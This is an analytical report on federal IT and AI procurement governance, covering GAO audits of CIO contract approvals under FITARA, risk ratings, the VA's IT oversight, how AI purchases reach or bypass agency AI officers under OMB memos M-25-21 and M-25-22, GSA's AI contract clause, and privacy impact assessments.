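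### Contracts that never reached the CIO

GAO's *Information Technology* (2018) describes two tests of the contract rule. The auditors left out Homeland Security, which they had recently reviewed, and the Defense Department, which the rule exempts.

To test whether the other 22 CFO Act agencies knew what IT they were buying, the auditors first asked each agency for its fiscal 2016 IT contracts and compared the lists with federal spending data. The agencies listed 78,249 contracts, to which they had committed $14.7 billion. The auditors found another 31,493, worth $4.5 billion. Eight agencies had missed more than 40 percent of their IT spending. Part of the gap came from a dispute over definitions, because one of the government's IT spending codes also covers jobs like repairing elevators. But 14 of the 22 agencies had not involved their purchasing offices in identifying IT, although OMB required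 it, and seven relied on program offices to declare it themselves.

For the second test, the auditors drew ten contracts at random from each of the ten agencies with the most IT spending and asked for proof that the CIO or a proper designee had approved the purchase. The rule did not cover four of the contracts. Of the other 96, only 11 had the required approval.

| Agency | Contracts properly approved | Contracts not properly approved | Possible value of those not approved |
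|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | 7 | 3 | $50.4 million |
| Justice | 3 | 7 | $26.8 million |
| Health and Human Services | 1 | 8 | $48.6 million |
| Veterans Affairs | 0 | 10 | $22.4 billion |
| NASA | 0 | 9 | $552.6 million |
| Commerce | 0 | 10 | $487.6 million |
| Treasury | 0 | 10 | $163.8 million |
| Agriculture | 0 | 10 | $30.3 million |
| Transportation | 0 | 10 | $28.0 million |
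| State | 0 | 8 | $4.3 million |

The audit found $23.8 billion in contracts without proper approval. That total includes every option an agency might later exercise. Ten contracts at Veterans Affairs account for 94 percent of it, and the other 75 contracts were worth about $1.4 billion. Ten contracts are too few to rank one agency against another.

The count of 11 also excludes many purchases that someone in the CIO's chain had seen. In 26 cases, a CIO or designee had approved a different document, such as a requisition, which usually lacks the detail of an acquisition plan. In 16 cases, the approving official was too junior or had a role that OMB had not approved. At one Treasury bureau, an IT project manager approved a purchase of more than $22 million, although bureau policy reserved that approval for much more senior officials.

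Other purchases never reached the CIO. Sixteen had no acquisition plan, so under OMB's rules the CIO should have reviewed the contract itself, but no CIO did. In two of these cases, a director in the Forest Service's purchasing office had waived the requirement for a plan, the only document that would have gone to the CIO.

By February 2024 agencies had carried out 38 of the audit's 39 recommendations, according to GAO. Agriculture made perhaps the most useful change. Its contracting officers may not invite bids for IT until the CIO's office has reviewed the purchase and issued an approval number, so a purchase cannot go ahead if the program office forgets to consult the CIO. The last open recommendation was for the Treasury, whose CIO personally reviews only purchases worth at least $68 million or lasting more than five years. The department had not been able to show that the CIO or a designee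 was approving the plans the auditors selected.

These audits checked whether CIOs had approved contracts, not whether they had read them first. They contain little evidence of how often CIOs refused purchases or insisted on changes.

### What agencies' own policies say

A contracting officer is more likely to consult the department's manual than an act of Congress, so a CIO's power depends partly on whether the manual mentions it. GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2018) compared the written policies of all 24 CFO Act agencies with the 35 key CIO responsibilities that GAO identified in law and OMB guidance. The report groups these responsibilities into six areas: leadership and accountability, strategic planning, workforce, budgeting, investment management and information security.

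No agency's policies covered the CIO's role completely, and most did not fully cover even one of the six areas. Officials at most agencies replied that their CIOs did the work anyway. That is plausible, since organizations often do work that their written policies don't describe. But the CIOs acknowledged that they were not always very effective in the six areas. Unwritten authority is also easy to dispute, particularly when a new CIO has to persuade a bureau chief that it exists.

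This problem has lasted longer than the gaps in contract procedures. In GAO's latest updates, dated December 2024 to August 2025, nine of the 15 cabinet departments still had open recommendations. The Treasury had yet to deal with 19 of its 28 gaps, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development with 16 of its 24. A closed recommendation does not always mean the work is finished, since GAO closed the Justice Department's after it had fully addressed two responsibilities and only partially addressed eight.

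OMB was partly at fault because its guidance omitted some of the CIO's duties and did not ensure that CIOs had a significant role in budget decisions. President Trump partly fixed this with a 2018 executive order that put CIOs on every board with authority over IT investments. In January 2025, however, OMB still had not defined what authority a CIO must have over IT spending for an agency to report that the CIO controls it. Two agencies could therefore report the same share of spending under CIO control even if their CIOs had quite different authority.

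### Risk ratings that ran low

CIOs' risk ratings on the Dashboard are a good test of how they use power they clearly have, because no contracting officer or bureau chief can keep them from rating honestly. In October 2026, GAO's *IT Dashboard* compared CIOs' ratings of 53 investments with the auditors' own assessments. The two matched in 27 cases, and the auditors saw more risk than the CIO in 24 and less in two.

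The sampled projects came from 12 agencies, and each had at least $35 million in planned development spending, according to Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Finds Federal IT Risk Ratings Understated* (2026). The auditors scored each project from the agency's own risk register, a running list of what could go wrong. Some agencies objected, fairly, that their CIOs consider more than the register. But extra information alone should lower some ratings and raise others, so a split of 24 to two suggests that the ratings lean toward optimism.

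This is partly because agencies had not updated 21 of the 53 ratings as often as their own schedules required. At Health and Human Services, layoffs in April 2025 affected the team responsible for the ratings while it was updating them. A CIO may also hesitate to rate a colleague's project as high risk after supporting it in the budget, though the audit does not establish that any CIO did this.

An optimistic rating matters because FITARA requires a review only after four consecutive quarters at high risk. Health and Human Services and Education rated some projects less often than quarterly, and Bureaucracy Times reasonably infers that such ratings may never trigger the review. In preliminary findings from an earlier audit, GAO identified eight agencies that had to hold reviews because they had investments at high risk for four quarters in a row. Five held no review, and the other three held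 reviews that did not cover what the law requires. FITARA also requires OMB to review agencies' IT portfolios, but MeriTalk reports that OMB has stopped, citing a lack of resources.

The ratings may have improved somewhat since 2016, when auditors found that CIOs had understated the risk of 60 of 95 investments. The two audits covered different projects, so the drop in understated ratings from 63 to 45 percent is only a rough guide. OMB announced in April 2026 that it would retire the Dashboard and build a simpler system, but gave no date. The 2026 audit made 17 recommendations to nine agencies, and the departments of Commerce and Defense rejected theirs (Bracken, 2026, *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says*). Representative Walkinshaw wants to revive the scorecards once used to grade agencies on FITARA (Wakeman, 2026, *Walkinshaw wants congressional oversight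 to include FITARA reboot*).

### Savings and closed data centers

FITARA's supporters often point to the data centers agencies have closed and the money this saved. The law requires each agency to send OMB an inventory of its data centers, a plan for consolidating them and quarterly progress updates. It also requires OMB to set a savings goal and report the results each year.

It is hard to determine how much of this is due to the CIO's new powers. According to GAO, OMB began its campaign to close data centers in 2010, more than four years before FITARA. Agencies would have closed some of them without the law. FITARA's section on data centers also works by making agencies count and report, and does not rely on the CIO's right to approve contracts. Closing a half-empty data center is one of the easier things for a CIO to ask for, because it saves money that the agency head can use elsewhere.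 The closures are therefore weak evidence that CIOs can stop a program that a senior colleague wants.

The 2011 survey contains more direct evidence for strong CIOs. One agency had given its CIO complete control of the IT budget and all IT staff, and the CIO said this made rapid changes possible. At another, the bureau CIOs had begun to work for the agency's CIO, who reported fewer duplicate investments. These are the CIOs' own accounts of their success, and they predate FITARA. Both agencies made the changes by their own decision, without a new law.

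Agencies have also acted on many of auditors' IT recommendations. By January 2025, agencies and OMB had carried out about three-quarters of the 1,881 recommendations made since 2010, according to GAO. By May 2017, they had carried out 47 percent of the 803 made from 2010 to 2015. Agencies have had more time to finish the older recommendations, so FITARA can explain only part of the improvement. Still, agencies evidently respond to public pressure from auditors, even if it takes years.

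### Veterans Affairs and the limits of holding the money

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a dedicated IT appropriation, so it is a good test of whether control of money is enough. GAO reports that VA requested $5.78 billion for IT in fiscal 2023. Of this, $4.15 billion was for running existing systems, $1.49 billion for pay and related costs, and only about $142 million for developing new systems.

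VA OIG's *VA's Implementation of the FITARA Chief Information Officer Authority Enhancements* found that a 2017 revision of the department's main IT policy limited the CIO's oversight to technology that was paid for from VA's dedicated IT appropriation or connected to its network. A medical office could therefore avoid that oversight by buying equipment with other funds and keeping it off the network. FITARA makes no such exception, and the inspector general concluded that VA had not met the law's requirements on contracts and budgets in fiscal 2018. The CIO did not review about 70 percent of IT acquisitions during a period in 2017 and 2018, according to Washington Technology's *CIO left out of many VA IT contract awards* (2023).

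In December 2019, VA gave its CIO authority over all of its technology spending. Federal News Network's *In 2020, VA CIO finally received oversight over all IT spending* notes that this came five years after Congress passed FITARA. A dedicated appropriation, a statute and a department-wide instruction now supported the CIO's authority.

Purchases still got past the CIO. GAO's *IT Management* (2023) examined 11,644 new IT contract actions from March 2018 to September 2021, and VA could not show CIO approval for 4,513 of them, or 39 percent. Part of that period came before the 2019 change, so the auditors' closer review of 26 contract actions from fiscal 2021 is more informative. Fourteen had no record of the CIO's approval, and contracting offices that did not specialize in IT had handled 13 of those 14. The auditors chose the 26 to cover a range of sizes and offices, so these proportions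 are not estimates for the whole department.

Carol Harris, who directed the audit, told Federal News Network that contracting officers skipped the review because they "just simply forgot" or did not know about it. VA's contracting software had no automatic check to remind them. The auditors recommended adding one and VA agreed, but by November 2024 it had supplied no evidence that it had done so. The two recommendations to VA from the 2018 contract audit were by then officially complete, because the department had written the required policies in November 2019.

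The dedicated appropriation also did not lead VA's CIO to report risk frankly. All six VA investments in the 2026 Dashboard audit carried more risk than the CIO had reported, and the CIO had given four of them the lowest possible risk rating. VA accepted the finding and promised to reassess the ratings by the end of the year.

VA's effort to modernize its health records shows a different limit of financial control. The right to approve a budget does not give anyone the ability to write a reliable schedule. Three attempts failed over two decades before the department began a fourth in 2017. Auditors made 18 recommendations about this fourth attempt, including on cost estimates, scheduling, testing and whether doctors and nurses could use the system. VA deployed the system at 13 sites in 2026. By November, 11 of the recommendations were still incomplete, down from 14 in August, according to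 EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026).

A CIO's control over budgets and contracts also depends on the post being filled. FedScoop reported that VA officials told auditors in 2026 that they would consider a new IT governance board once the department had a permanent CIO, which it had lacked since January 2025.

### Missing power and unused power

Before FITARA, many CIOs lacked power they needed. Thirteen of the 30 CIOs in the 2011 survey could not cut off money for a failing project, and advising an agency head who isn't listening is a poor substitute for that power. The auditors were right that the law gave CIOs broad responsibility, but responsibility for investments is hard to enforce when no specific decision requires the CIO's signature.

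The law still has gaps. The contract rule does not cover the Defense Department, which has a very large technology budget. CIOs at other agencies can block a new contract but can only advise the agency head to end a system already in use.

Most of the failures since 2014 had causes other than a lack of CIO authority. CIOs already had the authority to keep risk ratings current and to hold the reviews that FITARA requires when an IT investment has been rated high risk for a year. They did not always use it, sometimes because they had too few staff. They also had authority over approvals but sometimes let these pass to officials who were too junior.

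The missing contract approvals are harder to classify. A CIO can't use a legal veto on a purchase they never hear about, so calling that power unused wrongly blames the CIO. Program offices didn't identify purchases as IT, purchasing offices didn't forward them, and departments left the CIO's role out of their manuals. A stronger veto would not have helped, but Agriculture's approval number probably would have, because it stops a purchase that nobody thought to report.

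FITARA did make these failures visible. Under Clinger-Cohen, nobody could count how often an agency head ignored good advice. Under FITARA, auditors could check the files for approvals before contract awards, report that 85 of 96 were missing, and press agencies until nearly all had changed their procedures. M-25-21 gives auditors a similar record for waivers, but much less to check when an agency buys AI without the AI officer's knowledge.

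## How AI purchases reach or bypass the AI officer

An agency can lawfully buy an AI system, use it and renew the contract without its AI officer's approval. It needs the officer's signature only for a waiver or a pilot, and it may well have signed the contract by the time a program office asks for either. The agency's own purchasing procedures mostly determine whether the officer hears about a purchase earlier.

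OMB set the rules for those procedures in Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, which it issued as a companion to M-25-21 on the same day. The memo covers contracts that result from solicitations, or invitations to bid, issued from the end of September 2025, and renewals of older contracts after that date. Agencies had until December 29, 2025, to update their purchasing policies to comply.

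### From need to renewal

Suppose the benefits department buys its fraud score through an ordinary competition.

| Stage | Who decides | What M-25-22 asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the need | Program office | A team of officials with relevant expertise, and an early finding, as far as practicable, on whether a high-impact use is likely |
| Market research | Program office and contracting officer | Thorough research, with demonstrations in realistic conditions where practicable |
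| Solicitation | Contracting officer, using the program office's requirements | Notice to bidders, when practicable, that a high-impact use is likely, and of the documents they will have to supply |
| Award | Contracting officer, once the CIO has approved | Tests of the proposed systems, as far as practicable, and contract terms on data, privacy, monitoring and the minimum practices |
| Authority to operate | The official who accepts the security risk | An authorization before deployment |
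| Deployment | The official who accepts the AI risk; the AI officer for waivers and pilots | Compliance with M-25-21 |
| Monitoring | Program office and contracting officer | A watch on performance and on new risks to privacy and civil rights |
| Renewal | Contracting officer, at the program office's request | The same rules as for a new contract, and criteria for ending use where practicable |

The AI officer appears in only one row, and those powers come from M-25-21. M-25-22 tells agencies to let "relevant agency officials" review planned AI purchases and offer feedback. Its examples of relevant expertise range from cybersecurity to program evaluation but do not include the AI officer. Most agencies would presumably count their AI officer as relevant, but this review would not give the officer the power to approve purchases. M-25-22 has a firmer rule for privacy officers, whom agencies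 must involve early, including before the solicitation, whenever the AI will handle personal information.

The CIO has much more power over AI purchases than the AI officer does, because FITARA requires the CIO's approval. Under M-25-21, the AI officer only advises on AI investments, and a program office can reject the advice. An AI officer who is also the CIO can refuse a purchase as CIO. Any other AI officer who wants to stop a contract has to persuade the CIO, the contracting officer or someone above them.

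Agencies can go further than the memo. The General Services Administration (GSA), for example, has a team that reviews potentially high-impact uses, according to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists. But Langevin also notes that agencies and vendors have had trouble working out when in a purchase to assess risks and impacts. M-25-22 calls for an early guess about whether the use will be high-impact, while M-25-21 requires the full impact assessment only before deployment. The department could therefore sign a five-year contract in March and finish the assessment in November, after it has paid to connect the model to its claims system.

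### How AI arrives without a fresh review

That sequence starts with a decision to buy AI, but agencies often get AI without one, when a vendor adds it to software they already use. M-25-22 does not cover common commercial products with AI embedded in them. To decide whether a product is exempt, an agency considers whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial uses apart from AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests text is exempt, but one the agency uses mainly for its AI probably isn't.

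The exemption is sensible, since an agency can't convene a team of specialists for every spelling checker. But it is based on the type of product, even though the harm depends on how the product is used. If the department's office software gains a button that summarizes long documents, caseworkers may start to rely on it for claimants' medical files without the department having bought anything. For products that the memo does cover, agencies "should consider" requiring vendors to warn them before adding AI features. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes a harmless example: GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for.

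Government-wide deals move much of the purchase to another agency. GSA launched its OneGov program in April 2025 and that August announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GSA negotiates the price and general terms, and other agencies place orders. More deals have followed. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes one with a small Maryland company that offers discounted licenses and pilots until September 2028.

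These deals save money and spare agencies from repeating the same negotiation. GSA also tests leading models for USAi, its shared chatbot platform. But GSA can't judge a use it doesn't know about, and a program manager may take the GSA deal as proof that someone has checked the model for the job. An agency that orders through GSA still has to apply the minimum practices to any high-impact use, but low prices make the order easier to miss. At the Treasury, the CIO personally reviews only the largest and longest purchases, so a subordinate would review a discounted chatbot license, if anyone did.

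Using an existing contract can also limit an agency's power to require testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used one for generative AI to help communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have missed the agency's deadlines. Officials told GAO that they then could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

Research agreements take AI further from the normal process. M-25-22 excludes AI bought for research, unless the research is meant to develop a particular application for the agency. Congress also lets some agencies sign "other transaction agreements", which mostly fall outside federal purchasing regulations. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed such agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with four leading AI companies. These agreements attract firms that avoid ordinary government contracts, but officials must decide which of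 the usual protections to include. At the Defense Department a prototype can lead to a production agreement, so protections left out of the first agreement may be missing from the second.

When a federal agency funds AI through a grant, it may not be the buyer. M-25-22 covers AI acquired by or on behalf of an agency. If a state uses grant money to buy an AI tool that scores fraud risk in a benefits program the state runs itself, the federal AI officer has no purchase to review.

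Contractors also use their own AI tools. The benefits department might pay a company to sort medical records, and the company's staff might use a chatbot to summarize them. M-25-22 does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by choice, though it directs agencies to consider whether to require disclosure. If an agency never asks, it could easily mistake a chatbot's summary for one written by a nurse.

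### GAO's review of 13 purchases

Between October 2024 and April 2026, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions: four each at Defense and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. The auditors chose them for variety, including both commercial and custom-built products, which ranged from office chatbots to a system that helps assess veterans' benefit claims. They searched public inventories and news reports to find candidates, and learned of one recent system only because agency leaders suggested it. The Defense Department also let them review a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

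The 44 contracts and agreements the auditors read can't be generalized to all federal AI buying. They date from September 2018 to February 2025, so they show the buying practices M-25-22 was meant to change, but not whether it has changed them.

The agencies had bought AI in almost every way open to them. Some wrote their own requirements and ran a competition, while others accepted what a vendor offered. Most of the contracts were for services, in which the vendor supplies AI continuously and can keep changing it after the agency approves it.

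Officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, described the same six difficulties: finding technical experts, securing data rights, buying quickly, writing requirements, testing, and predicting costs. Several of these affect whether an AI officer can do the job. Staff buying the benefits system at Veterans Affairs struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. Managers of Maven, a military program that analyzes images to identify potential targets, could not hold vendors to account because the early contracts lacked clear requirements.

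The shortcuts are appealing in large part because purchasing is slow. Senior leaders at Veterans Affairs said a standard contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. An AI officer who adds another review to that process will meet resistance even from managers who care about safety.

GAO made one modest recommendation to each of the four agencies whose purchases it examined, and all four agreed. Each agency is to require its officials to record lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract language, and submit them to a repository that GSA runs. GAO directed the recommendations through acquisition and management officials, and it did not test whether AI officers had known about or approved the 13 purchases. No audit has yet searched contract files for the AI officer's approval, as the 2018 audit did for the CIO's.

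### GSA's contract clause

A contract can fill some of the gaps in an agency's knowledge by requiring the vendor to supply information. GSA released a first draft of a standard AI clause in March 2026, after all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the order to the company's dispute with the Defense Department, which had reportedly demanded to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". GSA's draft would have given the government a similarly broad license. GSA pulled back from this in its second draft, in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

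The final clause took effect on October 19. GSA issued it as a "class deviation" from its purchasing regulations, which means it applies before formal rulemaking and GSA can rescind it. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts but don't have to (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and other products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, which matters because vendors often write those terms in their own favor. But the clause would probably not apply to some of the systems most likely to harm people, such as facial recognition and conventional fraud scores computed from claims data.

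Suppose instead that the benefits department buys a language model that reads claim files and drafts fraud referrals. The table combines Will and Wiley's accounts with more detailed ones from Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026).

| Subject | What the agency gets | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | Notice within seven days of a material change that worsens bias, accuracy or safeguards | The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, which may already be in use |
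| Replacement models | Access to the new model alongside the old one, for 30 days (major versions) or 15 (minor versions) | The vendor must only make "reasonable efforts" |
| Testing | A right to run automated tests on the system as its users have it | The agency needs its own tests and people to run them |
| Activity records | A summary of the system's intermediate steps and the sources it retrieved | Covers only what the system records, and does not explain the model's reasoning |
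| Violations | Notice within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause | Goes to the contracting officer |
| Suspension | A right to stop using the model at any time | Someone at the agency has to decide to use it |

The terms are weaker when the contractor resells another company's model, as many do. If that company retires the model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the notice and must make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava, who advises private buyers to copy parts of the clause, points out that a contractor can't control the retirement date of a model it doesn't own.

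Vendors had objected strongly to the earlier drafts. Palantir called on GSA to withdraw the rule, and Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft and Nvidia also had major complaints. One complaint was that the rule might exclude open-source AI. In response, GSA relaxed its foreign-control requirements for models whose code and training data are public, but not for models whose developers publish only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Nvidia argued that a company's duties should depend on whether it handles government data, not on whether it made the model, and GSA largely accepted this for subcontractors.

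The most disputed language required "unbiased AI principles", which a July 2025 executive order makes a condition of federal purchases. GSA removed most of that language. Vendors must now make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and vendors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods related to the principles.

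*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people will disagree about what counts as ideological. She worried that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose output they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed that an official could still pressure a vendor, but thought the shorter text left much less room for it. GSA replied that its revisions had clarified vendors' duties and made the clause more commercially workable. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still feared that parts of the clause would keep technology companies out of the federal market.

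A more ordinary problem for an AI officer is that the vague wording could lead an agency with two model testers to spend their time looking for political slant and never check whether the model produces false accusations against disabled claimants.

### What the terms reveal, and when refusal is cheap

If the department's contract includes every term in the clause, its AI officer can learn whether the vendor has noticed a decline in the model's performance, whether a replacement is coming and which files the model consulted. To learn how often the model wrongly flags people with rare conditions, the officer still needs a test on realistic disability claims. M-25-22 rightly says that the agency should define the data for such tests and keep them from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the model to them.

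Contract terms also do little to track how an agency uses a model. A program office could start by using the model to draft letters and later use it to rank claimants for investigation, without changing the model or the contract in a way that would trigger a notice. Even if the vendor sends a notice on time, it may not get past the contracting officer unless the agency has a rule for forwarding it. The terms are therefore most valuable for the rights they give the agency to test the model and to stop using it, and are a poor substitute for knowing how it performs.

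Refusing a purchase before the solicitation wastes the least work, because the program office loses only some staff time. But the AI officer then has little evidence, because there is no particular product to test. The best time to refuse is usually after vendors have submitted proposals and before the agency picks one, because it can test the competing models and still choose another vendor or none. The Army did something like this when it rejected a vendor's proposal to charge about $300,000 a year per vehicle for targeting software, which would have cost more than $500 million a year across the fleet. Maven's managers now buy small trials from several vendors before they commit to a large contract.

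Rejecting an AI system costs more after the contract is awarded, though it may still be worthwhile. In January 2023 Veterans Affairs retired a system that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, after deciding that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. The department lost what it had spent on development, but no clinic depended on the system because it had never gone into production. Dropping a system already in use can be harder, because staff may have forgotten the old process or left. Even if the agency ends a contract because the vendor broke it, GSA's clause limits the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25 percent of the order's value.

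The AI officer's formal powers mostly apply at deployment, when refusing a system has already become expensive. The officer can still use them earlier. If the officer tells the fraud program before the solicitation that the department will get no waiver for a system that lacks an appeals process, the program has a good reason to buy one that can support appeals. The warning takes almost no effort, but the officer can give it only after hearing about the purchase.

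Renewal gives an agency a second chance to reconsider a purchase, because it can let an option lapse without terminating the contract. FEMA staff found that a model used to assess disaster damage from aerial images performed poorly at distinguishing types of dwellings. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA then extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months. An AI officer who reviewed only the file would have had no reason to object to the extension.

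## Privacy review before a system is deployed

Since 2002, federal law has required agencies to assess how a new computer system will affect people's privacy before they buy or build it. An AI impact assessment is due only before deployment, so privacy officers are supposed to get early notice that AI officers lack. But agencies have often started the privacy work late or skipped it, and early notice has not always been enough to stop a system.

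### What section 208 requires

Section 208 of the E-Government Act requires a privacy impact assessment when an agency develops or buys technology that collects, maintains or disseminates information about identifiable people. An agency also needs one before it starts a new electronic collection of such information from ten or more members of the public. OMB's guidance also requires one when a change to an existing system creates new privacy risks, as can happen when an agency moves paper files into a database or applies new technology to data it already holds. Even if the benefits department's fraud score used only old claims records, it would probably need an assessment because it would apply new technology to them.

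The assessment must cover what information the agency will collect and why, how the agency will use and secure it, who else will receive it, and what notice and choice people will have. OMB also wants agencies to discuss the risks, the alternatives and the reasons for the final design. Agencies must list the choices they made as a result of the assessment, which is a good test of whether the assessment changed anything.

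The agency's CIO or an equivalent official must review the document. The agency must then publish it "if practicable", though it may withhold material for security reasons or to protect sensitive information.

Section 208 sets no penalty for a missing assessment and does not require the agency to shut the system down. The budget process was supposed to provide the main pressure to comply, because agencies had to send OMB their assessments when they requested funding. OMB (2003) set an October 3 deadline that year for assessments supporting fiscal 2005 requests. But *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) found that OMB had left privacy to a policy analyst with little authority to challenge an agency. OMB later encouraged agencies to release assessments only after their budgets were final, when public comments could no longer affect funding.

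### How Homeland Security reviews a system

DHS adds a screening step before the assessment. Suppose that FEMA, which is part of DHS, wants a fraud score for disaster aid claims.

1. The program office fills in a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that describes the system and the people whose information it will use. Privacy officials read the form and decide whether the score needs a full assessment.
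2. If it does, the program office and privacy staff write the privacy impact assessment, and the department's chief privacy officer approves it.
3. If FEMA will look up records by a person's name or number, the Privacy Act of 1974 requires a public notice, called a system of records notice. The notice describes the records and the "routine uses" for which FEMA may share them without the person's consent. FEMA might be able to rely on a notice that it has already published.

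The threshold analysis is the most useful step for an officer who needs to learn about systems early. The program office submits a few pages before anyone has decided whether the system is risky, and someone outside the program makes that decision.

Several privacy documents can cover one system. DHS's assessment of radio chips in border crossing cards, for example, covers the chips, while separate assessments and notices cover the card programs that use them. This avoids a lot of repetition, but it lets officials argue that an older document already covers a new tool.

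### One technology at two departments

In the mid-2000s, DHS and the State Department both planned to put radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips in travel documents. An RFID reader can collect the chip's data without touching the document or alerting the person carrying it. Bamberger and Mulligan, law professors at Berkeley, compared the two projects because the departments had the same legal duty and OMB guidance and were considering the same basic technology.

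The State Department wanted to put an RFID chip in each new passport, holding the bearer's photo and the details printed on the data page. Its public privacy assessment was seven paragraphs long and did not mention RFID, identify any privacy risks, or discuss alternatives. When the department proposed the passport rule in February 2005, it rejected encryption on the grounds that the chip would hold only what anyone could already read on the page. But a chip can transmit that information from inside a traveler's pocket, when the traveler has not chosen to open the passport.

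Internal documents show that State Department staff were discussing "skimming", or reading a passport's chip without the owner's knowledge, as early as January 2003. The department did not order tests for it until February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment. After public criticism, it added shielding to the passport cover, a code to lock the chip, and encryption. The passports came out a year late, and the department had never properly considered whether RFID was the right technology.

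DHS planned to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry across land borders, as part of its US-VISIT entry and exit program. Each chip would hold only a number linked to a record in a DHS database. Bamberger and Mulligan point to two privacy assessments, of eight and 33 pages, that described how data would move through the system, who could see it and how DHS would deal with each threat. The chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, also met with privacy and immigration groups, and DHS took up some of their concerns in later assessments and in the design. OMB's guidance had allowed agencies to skip the assessment for systems that held information only about foreigners.

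DHS abandoned the chips in February 2007. The chips had proved unreliable in tests, and they could not confirm that the person leaving the country was the person who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy review contributed greatly to this scrutiny. That is plausible, but the department's stated reason was that the chips did not serve their purpose, so the case is weak evidence that a privacy officer can stop a system that works.

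### Why the same duty produced different results

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference first to Kelly's position. Privacy was her whole job, and she reported directly to Secretary Tom Ridge and had his support. At the State Department, privacy was one of many duties of the assistant secretary for administration, and the civil servants who handled it day to day had much less standing.

Kelly also hired lawyers and technologists who had worked on privacy elsewhere, and she placed privacy officers inside DHS's operating units, including one for US-VISIT. She persuaded Ridge to create an outside committee, which gave program managers someone to answer to when OMB and Congress were paying little attention. Its members, mostly from business and universities, set their own agenda and questioned DHS officials at quarterly meetings.

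The committee is the weakest part of this explanation, because both US-VISIT assessments date from 2004 and DHS did not announce the committee's first members until February 2005. The committee could have influenced the later testing, but not the assessments. Its work on RFID also met resistance. In the Cato Institute's *Should Government Identity Documents Use RFID*, a member recalls that a draft report critical of the chips caused "consternation" in the DHS bureaus that planned to use them, and that the committee then put off adopting it. RFID Journal's *DHS Privacy Committee Finalizes Report on RFID IDs* notes that the final version came too late for passports.

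Pressure from Congress may explain part of the difference. In December 2003 Senator Joseph Lieberman, who wrote the E-Government Act, publicly accused DHS of violating the assessment requirement with its US-VISIT program. DHS published its first assessment by early February. His complaint could easily have hurried the department, but it does not explain why the assessment was good enough for the Center for Democracy & Technology to recommend as a model.

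US-VISIT was also a larger project that collected biometric data from visitors, so its assessments would have been longer in any case. But the smaller project's assessment should still have mentioned the chip it was meant to cover.

DHS also had the advantage of being new. Kelly set up her office while the department's other routines were still forming, whereas the State Department had issued passports for generations. Most AI officers are joining agencies that, like the State Department, already have settled routines.

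The record of the rest of the department is the strongest evidence against calling DHS's structure a success. In fiscal 2006, 76 percent of the DHS systems that needed an assessment lacked a complete or current one, compared with 16 percent across the government. In March 2007, Koontz testified for GAO in *Homeland Security* (2007) that the department still needed to pay more attention to privacy as it developed programs. GAO had found that DHS developed a data-mining tool called ADVISE without assessing its privacy risks. The State Department reported assessments for 151 percent of its systems, which mainly shows how unreliable the agencies' own counts were.

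By then Kelly and Ridge had both left. Kelly's post was empty for ten months, and her successor was less assertive and had less experience with privacy policy. The new secretary, Michael Chertoff, moved some of the privacy office's authority to a central policy office. The law that created the post had not changed, so it cannot by itself explain the quality of the US-VISIT review. It gave Kelly a strong position, but she needed a skilled staff and a supportive secretary to make full use of it. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered.

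### What agencies told auditors in 2022

GAO's *Dedicated Leadership Can Improve Programs and Address Challenges* (2022) provides much broader evidence on whether the State Department's difficulties were unusual. GAO compared the policies of the 24 CFO Act agencies with key practices for a privacy program and surveyed the agencies' privacy officials.

All 24 agencies had a senior official for privacy and written procedures for privacy impact assessments. The gaps were in connecting privacy to other decisions.

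| Practice | Agencies with full policies, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Procedures for privacy impact assessments | 24 |
| Coordination with information security | 22 |
| A role for privacy officials in IT budget reviews | 16 |
| A strategy for continuous monitoring of privacy controls | 14 |
| A role for privacy officials in authorizing systems that hold personal information | 12 |
| A strategy for managing privacy risk | 10 |

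Half of the agencies could therefore produce an assessment without fully defining privacy officials' role in the decision to let the system run. Some said they involved privacy officials anyway, but could not show it in their policies.

Twenty agencies reported that the assessments were generally useful for influencing a system's design, and 22 reported that the assessments helped to manage privacy risks. Two outside experts compared an assessment to a "speed bump" that makes an agency slow down before making a harmful decision.

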